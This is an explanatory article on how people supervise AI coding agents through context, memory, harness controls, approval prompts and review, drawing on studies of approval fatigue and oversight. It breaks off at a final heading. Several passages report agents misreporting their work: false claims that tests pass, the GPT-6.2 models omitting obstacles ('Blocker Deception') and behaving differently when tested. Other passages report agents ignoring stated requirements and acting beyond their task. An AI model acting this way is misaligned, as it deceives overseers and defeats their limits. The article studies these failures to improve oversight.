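# Human feedback and memory in supervising AI agents on delegated tasks

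## What it means to delegate a task to an AI agent

Delegating a task to an AI agent means handing a piece of work, usually described in a few sentences of ordinary language, to a computer system that carries it out. The system opens files, runs programs, searches the web or sends messages, and reports back when it has finished. An agent may already have changed something by the time the person reads its answer, whereas a chatbot only returns text for the person to act on. People use agents most in software work, and most of the measurements come from there too.

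Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, so that someone has to answer for the outcome. They list features of a task that affect how safely a person can hand it over. These include how hard it is to verify the result, whether the effects can be undone, and how much success is a matter of taste. Sending an email, for instance, is irreversible, unlike drafting one.

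Delegating tasks to machines under human supervision is older than language models. In the 1970s, engineers working on machines for places people could not easily reach described supervisory control, in which a device with its own sensors and computer runs by itself for short periods while a person monitors it and occasionally intervenes or reprograms it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the idea for undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Conversational AI reached a wide public in late 2022, answering one message at a time. That same autumn, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a language model alternate written reasoning with actions and use the results. With only one or two worked examples in its input, the model beat specially trained systems by 34 percentage points on a text-based game and by 10 on a simulated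 shopping site. Current agents alternate between reasoning and acting in the same way for hours.

An agent consists of a model and a harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the model as a learned function from input to output: text or images go in, and text comes out. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) says a system needs four things to count as a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change something outside itself; management of what enters and leaves the model's input; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both qualify.

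### One task from start to finish

Suppose a programmer who maintains a web shop tells an AI agent, "Orders placed just after midnight show the previous day's date. Fix it and prepare the change for review." In a review, a colleague reads the proposed change before it is added to the shared code.

The harness combines those two sentences with other text to form the context, which is all the model can read at that moment. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the context contains at OpenAI. It starts with general instructions for the model, a description of each tool (one of them runs commands on the computer), and a message stating which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission. Then come any standing instructions that the user or the project keeps on file, with the more specific ones later, and a note of the folder in which the agent is working.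 The programmer's request is only the last few lines. Other people wrote most of the context, and the effects can puzzle users. For example, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that credits itself as co-author of a change although the user never asked for that. The rule may have come from text that the harness adds.

The model now outputs either a final message or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something specific. Here it would probably propose running the project's automatic tests. The proposal has no effect until the harness acts on it, and the harness can execute it, refuse it, or stop and ask the programmer. If the harness runs the tests, it adds the results to the context and calls the model again with the full context, and the model proposes the next step. Anthropic's example of such a task has six steps: run the tests, read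 the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In the midnight case, the search might lead to a function that uses the wrong time zone, and the repair might be a single line. A few more calls would add a test for orders at 00:05, record the change in the project's history, and write a description for the reviewer.

The loop stops when the model's output contains a message for the user and no further tool call. Bolin points out that this message ends the turn and returns control to the person, though the main product is often the edited code. Because the message is model output like any other, it may contain a false claim, such as that all tests pass, and the bare loop would still end. De Macedo gives such false reports of success as the reason a harness needs checks written in ordinary code, and calls a polite instruction against them "the weakest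 of controls".

### Why the next session starts blank

The following week the programmer asks for another fix, and the agent has no memory of the midnight bug, because the model's weights did not change during the work and the model retains nothing between calls. In Codex every call is stateless, meaning that the harness resends the whole conversation each time. This resending is why the agent seems to remember things within a session, which is one continuous run of work. A new session starts a new document. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers, who say the core challenge of long-running agents is that each session "begins with no memory of what came before".

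Some information carries over from one session to the next. The repaired code and its recorded history stay in the project, where a later session can read them. The programmer can also reopen the old session, and the harness then reloads the conversation. An instruction file, which contains standing guidance that the harness loads into the context, could include a line such as "convert every order time to the shop's time zone". The agent can also save its own notes, known as agent memory. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main notes file, whichever limit comes first. The tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model open stored files when it needs them. The model can use any of this information only once it is in the new context as text.

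Text can also drop out before a session ends, because the context has a maximum length. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and all their output takes up room. Harnesses handle this through compaction, which replaces older parts of the session with a summary. Anthropic warns that its summaries keep the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A programmer's correction may therefore be lost within hours, with no sign to the programmer.

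### Three places where behaviour can change

Researchers write a single step of an agent's work in one line:

a ~ π_θ(· | c)

Here c is the context and θ stands for the model's weights. The probability distribution π_θ(· | c) gives the probability that a model with those weights will produce each possible action after reading that context. The sign ~ means that the action a is drawn from this distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions.

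Yao and colleagues used almost the same notation, with the context as the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Their innovation was to count a written thought as an action. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it is added to the context and so changes the probabilities of the next action. A user's correction also adds text to c, making some actions more likely and others less, but it does not by itself rule any action out.

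The formula leaves out what happens to an action after the model produces it. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) includes this step by describing a harness as three procedures. The first builds the context from the current state of the task. The second executes the model's action and returns an observation and a new state. The third is a stopping rule that ends the run. A software limit can act in the second procedure, so that the harness does not run a command to delete the order database even if the model produces one.

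An agent's behaviour can therefore change through its context, its weights or its harness. Chase (2026) makes the same division in *Continual learning for AI agents*.

| Place | Who can change it | When the change takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context: requests, corrections, instruction files, notes | The user, the user's team, the agent itself | At the model's next call | Until compaction or the end of the session, unless a stored copy loads again |
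| Weights: training | Usually the company that makes the model | After a training run and a release | In every session with that version of the model |
| Harness: permissions, tools, checks | The product's developer; users and organisations through its settings | At the next action the harness handles | Until someone alters the setting or the code |

Chase, who writes for the agent-software company LangChain, counts instructions that ship with every copy of an agent as part of the harness. Under the formula, though, they belong to the context because they reach the model as text. A developer's instruction may carry more weight than a user's, but both only make actions more or less likely.

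Corrections take effect fastest in the context. In Claude Code, a correction typed while the agent is working reaches the model as soon as the running tool calls finish. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) compares the places where a lesson can be stored, which roughly trade speed for permanence. Text in the context works almost immediately but lasts only for the session. Records in an outside store survive the session, and a person can revise them one at a time. Training the weights suits stable and well-tested skills, because the model then needs no lookup, but it costs far more, can damage abilities the model already had, and makes a single lesson very hard to find and remove. Developers could in theory train a small set of extra weights for each user, but Chase reports that in practice they mostly train for the agent as a whole. The programmer's remark about time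 zones would reach the weights only if the company collected it with many others and trained on them, and the result would then apply to everyone.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the harness matters by running five models with downloadable weights under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The harness, together with its fit to the model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, though the models were of modest size and that share could well differ for the strongest ones. One model answered 49% of questions about long patient histories correctly under one harness and 77% under another. No harness was best across models and tasks.

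The places also interact. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reports that a trained model succeeded less often when researchers moved it to a new harness with better actions and kept its weights frozen. After further training under the new harness, it did better than it ever had under the old one. Training can also build into the weights behaviour that used to require a written instruction.

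### Supervision, feedback and memory

Supervision is everything a person does to direct and check a delegated task, from wording the request, through approvals and interruptions, to inspecting the result. Feedback is what a person communicates about the agent's work, such as an approval, a rejection, a correction or an edit to the code. (Engineers also call a failed test feedback, but it is an observation as defined above.) Memory is text stored outside the model that later sessions can read, whether a person or the agent wrote it. Some writers define memory more broadly. IBM counts the context as short-term memory, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* includes weights that keep changing after release.

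Delegation needs all three, first because a request never contains everything the person wants. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the research group's test tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the code. The group therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An agent without memory starts each session like a new hire. Experienced people are also poor judges of what a newcomer knows, which Tomašev and colleagues identify as the cause of under-specified requests in human organisations. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of realistic requests to coding agents, adds that users may leave out the behaviour they want, or the reason for it, because they do not realise the information is useful or have not yet decided. An agent can ask, or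 infer the answer from the code. But someone who has not yet decided what they want may only find out by looking at a result, and in that case feedback has to come afterwards.

The effect of an incomplete request depends on which part is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared full requests with versions that blurred or omitted one kind of information. Without a clear goal, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents in some runs paused to ask questions. Without clear background, agents used more computation and did no better. Without clear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. The last result is the most troubling for anybody who delegates, because the work looks finished. The agent in the web shop might correct the dates by rewriting old orders that the accounts department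 needs unchanged, and the tests would still pass. Somebody would have to notice the mistake and tell the agent, and the agent would need to have the rule next time.

A longer request would help, but not completely. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes cases in which the request states a requirement and the agent considers a solution that meets it, but then chooses one that does not. The agent justifies this choice with its own premises, including conclusions that the request never stated. Adding detail to the request is therefore unlikely to be an easy way to prevent such lapses.

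The person also doesn't watch every step. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring that is continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. Continuous monitoring would use up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. They also raise the management question of span of control, which here means how many agents one expert can oversee before fatigue lets errors through. The answer will depend on what the agents can break. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a programmer who looks only at the end can still restore the old version. It cannot do this for a remote database or for software already released to customers, so in those cases the check has to come before the action.

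## How people steer an agent before, during and after a task

A check before an action is the last chance to stop a step that nobody can undo, but people also steer the agent earlier and later in the task. The programmer in the web shop has already steered it by deciding what to ask for and what to forbid, and will steer it again when reviewing the finished change. The person sees something different at each of these points, and a mistake usually takes more work to fix the later it is found.

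Researchers have only recently begun to record how people steer agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 software developers, held in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work at least once a week, 12 of them daily, and most were veteran programmers. Twelve participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, because developers at other firms hesitated to discuss confidential work. The researchers identified four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing what it produced. They had asked about the time before, during and after a run, so these categories partly reflect their questions. The sample is too small to show how common each habit is, but the interviews let developers explain their reasons, which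 usage records don't capture.

### Five roles for the user

How much steering a person does depends partly on how the developer designed the agent. Engineers have ranked machines by their independence since Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's remaining role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. To show that autonomy is a design choice and doesn't simply follow from ability, they imagine the same model, with the same tools, being asked at every level to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

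| Role of the user | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search queries, summaries and lines of code while the user does the research | Direct the whole task; the agent acts only on the user's word |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works on some parts while the user works on others | Edit the plan and the shared document; take over any part |
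| Consultant | Leads the work and asks which literature to explore and whether its sources are reliable | Comment, pause the agent, request changes by message |
| Approver | Chooses sources and methods itself; asks for passwords and for a yes or no on important steps | Say in advance which actions need approval; accept or reject |
| Observer | Produces the full report and works around any obstacle | Read the activity log; switch the agent off |

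Consultants and approvers both answer the agent's questions, but the agent might ask a consultant what the report should contain and ask an approver to accept a format it has already chosen. Feng and colleagues think the approver's role suits tasks with many small, low-stakes decisions, though they worry that an inattentive approver will accept everything. They think the observer's role is justified mainly when the agent works in a sealed-off environment or when human involvement would demonstrably make the result worse. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has adopted the five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

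The roles describe moments in a task better than whole products. Our programmer is a collaborator while editing the agent's plan and an approver a minute later, when the harness prompts for permission to run a command. Someone who lets Claude Code run without approvals may look like an observer, but can still type a correction partway through the task, which this scheme doesn't allow an observer to do.

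To measure an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest running it on test tasks with no help at first, then adding more user involvement in each round until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, but they define its level by how much say its design gives the user.

### Setting the goal and the limits

Before the work starts, the person can't see what the agent will do but can still change the whole task by rewording a sentence. A gap in the instructions is easy to fix at this point and gets harder to fix later, because every subsequent step builds on it. In the web shop, typing "do not touch stored orders" would take a few seconds. Without that instruction, the accounts department may discover weeks later that the agent altered the records.

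The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed differed widely in how much they did at this point. One kept and added to a list of things the agent must never delete. Another called the project's instruction file "the most important asset" and revised it constantly. A third used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, and one used an agent that another team had set up and didn't know who had chosen the model.

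Participants often struggled to know how much to write. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent would write a program that stops at T, but an experienced programmer would have seen that the length of the stop should be adjustable. Another gave too much detail, telling the agent to use Python in projects where that was obvious. People also write these requests quickly. A participant who compared a good request to a coherent story estimated that there were about 15 seconds to write it.

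### Reviewing a plan

Many agents can write out a plan before they change anything. The plan is about a page long and names the files, the steps and the general approach, so a person can catch and correct a wrong approach with only a short read. If the web shop's agent is going to rewrite old orders, the plan is probably the easiest place to find out, because one line will mention it.

Participants put real effort into planning, mainly because they found it easier to change a design than finished code. They questioned the agent's choices ("why do you think we need two classes?") and divided large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One wrote the central piece of code by hand when the plan kept missing the point. One participant had learned not to leave the agent entirely alone after it made an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later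 in another.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that five participants treated the plan as a faithful account of the work and checked it instead of the code. But the model can depart from the plan at any call without reporting the change.

### Approving actions, watching and interrupting

Once work begins, the harness may show approval prompts, which request permission before a particular action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. The person sees one proposed step and can refuse it before it takes effect. Approving the wrong step can do far more damage to the live order database than to a file with a saved copy. However, the prompt rarely shows where the step is leading, and a long task can produce many prompts. Users can therefore switch to auto-approve, a mode in which actions go ahead without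 a person confirming each one, and Anthropic has since also automated some approvals.

People who stop approving each action can still watch a running record of the agent's commands, their results and parts of the model's written reasoning, and they can stop the agent at any point. If the agent goes wrong, they lose the work it did after the mistake, and it may have done something irreversible before they noticed.

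Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how often users do each of these things. It drew on whole Claude Code sessions, in which the researchers could see approvals and interruptions, and on 998,481 individual tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own products. The researchers could not reliably join the API calls into sessions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying records, so Claude classified the data.

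Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them ran Claude Code on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. At 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions increased as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The API data are consistent with this interpretation. A human was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving every step becomes impractical. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and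 that it matters more whether people are in a position to intervene.

The figures are good evidence that people approve less as they gain experience, but weaker evidence that they monitor more. Anthropic notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer all new users towards approvals. The auto-approve figures also cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had run about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. A turn without approval prompts may well also run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it.

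In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the person had received enough help to go on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. So perhaps a third of interruptions were corrections, and the interruption rate leaves out errors that nobody saw. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

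In the interviews, participants rarely watched an agent work, and when they did, they skimmed. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small, since an agent that finishes in a minute or two leaves little to watch. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and just as confident when it was, so even a person who follows the written reasoning closely can be misled.

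Interrupting an agent does not always correct its work either. One participant found that agents redirected mid-task did not recover, and now stops them, rewrites the request and starts again. Products have changed since those interviews. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model that users can steer while it is working "without losing context". Keeping the context preserves the useful part of a long run but also the mistaken steps, so starting again may still be better after the agent has gone badly wrong.

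Anthropic's numbers all come from one company's products, mostly from software work, between late 2025 and early 2026. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper bounds. The models of that time, such as Claude Opus 4.5, were also less capable than current ones, so users may have delegated more since then.

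### Answering the agent's questions

An agent can also stop on its own. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did. Across 500,000 turns that Claude ended itself, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35%, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and to ask for approval in 11%.

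When the agent asks the person a question, it often lists the options. Answering takes little effort and can change the direction of the whole task, but the agent has chosen both when to ask and which options to offer. If it asks whether to fix the dates in the database or on the web page, the programmer may pick one without realising that changing the time-zone setting would be enough. A careless answer then enters the context as the user's own instruction, which the agent has good reason to follow.

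Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that features such as a planning mode could affect the count. Nearly a quarter of the stops were about access or permission, which an agent may need even when it is certain. Questions that an agent fails to ask are harder to study. For example, agents in AM-Bench broke constraints that were unclear in the request.

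### An agent that learns when to ask

People differ in how often they want to hear from an agent. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. Their most common fear was of subtle bugs that get through review (13 of 21), followed by losing their understanding of the code (12). The paper also cites a 48-person experiment in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end.

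The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts its check-ins to the developer's past decisions. A developer can still lay down hard limits, such as never writing to a certain folder, and the software enforces these whatever the model proposes. For everything else, Hedwig describes each proposed action with 13 numbers. They include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions, and how confident the model says it is. A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes or no, turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

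p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

Here x stands for the 13 numbers, w for the coefficients that say how much each one matters, and b for a constant. In the researchers' demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a line in a summary for later inspection, and only those below 0.20 made the agent stop and ask. After every decision by the developer, Hedwig adjusts the coefficients. The usual rule for this is

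w ← w + η(y − p)x

where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and η sets the size of the step. A denial that the formula had not expected therefore changes more than one it had. The language model never sees the scores. Developers can inspect the coefficients and withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to the API, without erasing the rest.

The thresholds are more permissive than they may sound. If the score is read as a probability, 0.30 means that the developer would probably refuse, but Hedwig would still act and mention the action afterwards.

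Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in all, using two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, instead of human users. They gave Hedwig 20 made-up decisions from each developer and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which changes each would want to see first. For the cautious developer, the judge picked four changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, working from a written list of the same developer's preferences, asked about two and missed two of a kind that the list explicitly required it to raise. For the permissive developer, the judge picked no changes. Claude Code asked nothing, while Hedwig interrupted four times.

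This is weak evidence that the learning works. The researchers ran each condition once, and the cautious history produced only two more check-ins than the permissive one. They also left out Claude Code's ordinary approval prompts, which by default would have paused every edit for approval. In a separate exercise, they trained the formula on invented histories and reported how the coefficients moved, with a positive shift favouring automatic approval. The coefficient for risky kinds of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious developer and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one, the opposite of what one would expect. Other coefficients may have compensated, since the one for earlier denials moved in the expected direction for the cautious developer. The missed changes under Claude Code may be the more useful result, because they show an agent failing to follow a written request to be consulted.

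### Reviewing the result

When the task ends, the person sees the agent's closing message, the test results and a diff, which shows every line added or removed. They can reject the change, edit it or send it back, but they cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. A wrong assumption made in the first minute may also affect dozens of files by then. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls on its API were irreversible, so most mistakes that someone catches at this stage take little more than time to fix.

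People still have to check an agent's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two most capable models on the group's own index.

The interviewed developers talked about review more than any other form of oversight. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how the code worked. Others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Many found code they had not written slow to understand, and one of them spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size. When a developer sends work back, the agent may alter other parts of the code while making the fix, and a careful reviewer then has to read everything again.

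Developers take shortcuts to save time when they check an agent's work. They accept passing tests as proof that the code is right, which is reasonable only if the tests cover what matters. The web shop's tests would not cover the old orders. Developers also skim the agent's summary and compare it with the steps it described. When the code is unfamiliar, some trust the model, like the participant who released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit". Another participant gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two models can easily make the same mistake.

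Several of these shortcuts rely on the agent's own report, which may leave things out. OpenAI released two models in November 2026, and according to its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models' safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions.

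The rate in everyday use could be higher than in the tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so treats an unchanged score as a decline.

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. If the agent wrongly reports that all tests pass, the programmer can rerun them. But suppose the agent could not open the accounts department's file of sample orders, tested its repair on invented orders instead, and reported only that the dates are now correct. The programmer would see no reason in that message to check further. A reviewer can still find the error in the session's log, and a developer could have the harness list every failed tool call next to the agent's message, so that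 the reviewer learns the file could not be opened even when the model leaves this out.

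## How closely people check the actions they approve

A log of failed calls helps someone who reviews the work at the end. Someone answering approval prompts has to check just as carefully during the task, before each action runs, and may have to do so dozens of times a day. Most requests are harmless, such as running the tests again, but each one interrupts whatever the person was doing. After approving fifty harmless requests in a row, the person has learned that approving is nearly always right.

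The result is approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), judging an action properly would require an expert's view of each step, a memory of the agent's plan and earlier actions, and some foresight about unintended outcomes. Prompts seldom help, because they show a command but not its effects. A command that runs a script looks routine even when the script deletes many files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge the action.

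Many users respond to approval prompts by getting rid of them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small test of consent prompts, only 3 of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the same habit among users of OpenAI's Codex. They consider frequent prompts a security risk because frustrated users switch to a mode with no limits or write rules that allow almost any command.

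Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic suggests that many people approve by reflex. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of this, since a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. A plan also contains far more to disagree with than a single command does.

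### Two hundred prompts a day

Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did nothing. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

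Suppose that the programmer in the web shop answers 200 prompts in a day, that exactly one would do harm, and that it is equally likely to come at any point. Suppose also that the programmer is as attentive as those testers, with a 17% chance of noticing during the first 50 prompts and 5% during the other 150. The chance of stopping the harmful action on a given day is then

(50/200) × 0.17 + (150/200) × 0.05 = 0.08

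The table compares this programmer with two others. The seconds per prompt and the 90% are assumptions.

| Programmer | Seconds per prompt | Time spent per day | Chance of stopping the harmful action | Harmful actions let through in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | 1 | 3 minutes | 0% | 20 |
| As attentive as the testers | 5 | 17 minutes | 8% | About 18 |
| Reads every request | 30 | 100 minutes | 90% | 2 |

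The programmer in the middle row spends about three and a half hours answering prompts for every harmful action stopped. Even the one who approves without reading makes the right decision 99.5% of the time, and so sees little sign in daily work that anything is wrong. None of the three can stop an action that never produces a prompt, and even the most careful would find it hard to catch harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps.

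The testers were probably less careful than people are with their own work, because they had no real project to lose. Each of them saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

### A survey of 203 developers

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers' habits in their own projects. The researchers, most of them at North Carolina State University, recruited current users of coding agents over five weeks in August and September 2026. They used social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, as well as Prolific, a platform that supplies paid survey participants. Participants could earn $6 for a valid response, and the researchers received 583 submissions.

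The researchers kept 203 survey responses. They removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise unusable, or that failed an attention check, including five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. They removed another 251, all from the social media channel, because the respondents took less than 13 minutes on a survey meant to last 20 to 30. They then read 38 suspicious responses by hand and rejected seven. Half of the remaining respondents used agents daily, 79% used Claude Code, and 64% lived in the United States.

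The survey asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without close review. Some 64% of respondents answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. That criterion is fairly easy to meet, and the shares for individual types were much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Reviewing code carefully was not clearly linked to checking actions carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a real one is also possible, since the careful reviewers' odds could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.42 times those of the others. The two checks are different kinds of work. Code is already written when someone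 reviews it, and they can return to it later, but someone approving an action has to predict its effect, and the action may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more quickly, but most of the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show which came first. People who approve quickly may run into more incidents, or those who know the risks may prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it instead. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also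 reported checking six of the seven types of action less closely than others did.

Respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to documentation. In a statistical model, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%. The other 70.3% includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern across activities. How closely people supervise an agent therefore seems to depend much more on who is using it than on whether the work is documentation or security. Respondents who granted more autonomy also tended to examine approval requests less.

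Developers most often said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command, which approval prompts are mainly designed to catch. A programmer reviewing a request to run one command learns little about whether the agent has understood the task.

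Agents reduced the workload of 83% of respondents, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding code they had not written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

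All these answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be sensible, and the survey had no question about which actions respondents had already exempted from prompts. It therefore measures reported habits and can't show how many of those approvals were mistakes.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that trust, time pressure and the importance of the task all affected how closely people checked actions, and they warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The warning applies to tools such as Hedwig, which learns when to ask from a developer's past decisions and would ask less often if the developer kept approving actions because they were tired.

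### Asking about fewer actions

One remedy is to prompt people only about risky actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of every action as already showing strain, and cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Codex uses a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can read files, edit one folder and run local commands without approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, leaving 720 for somebody to judge.

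Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions about the ones that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group answered a prompt for every action and approved 40% of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the design blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than prompting for every action.

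The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had things under control, though Yan did not test this. People may also have wanted some of the actions they approved, since 88% of the group that saw every prompt accepted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone.

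*Options, Not Clicks* describes a system meant to limit the harm a careless click can do. Its "Always Allow" option applies only within a stated boundary, such as emails to one company's addresses, while an ordinary "Always Allow" would cover every use of the email tool.

### Showing what an action will do

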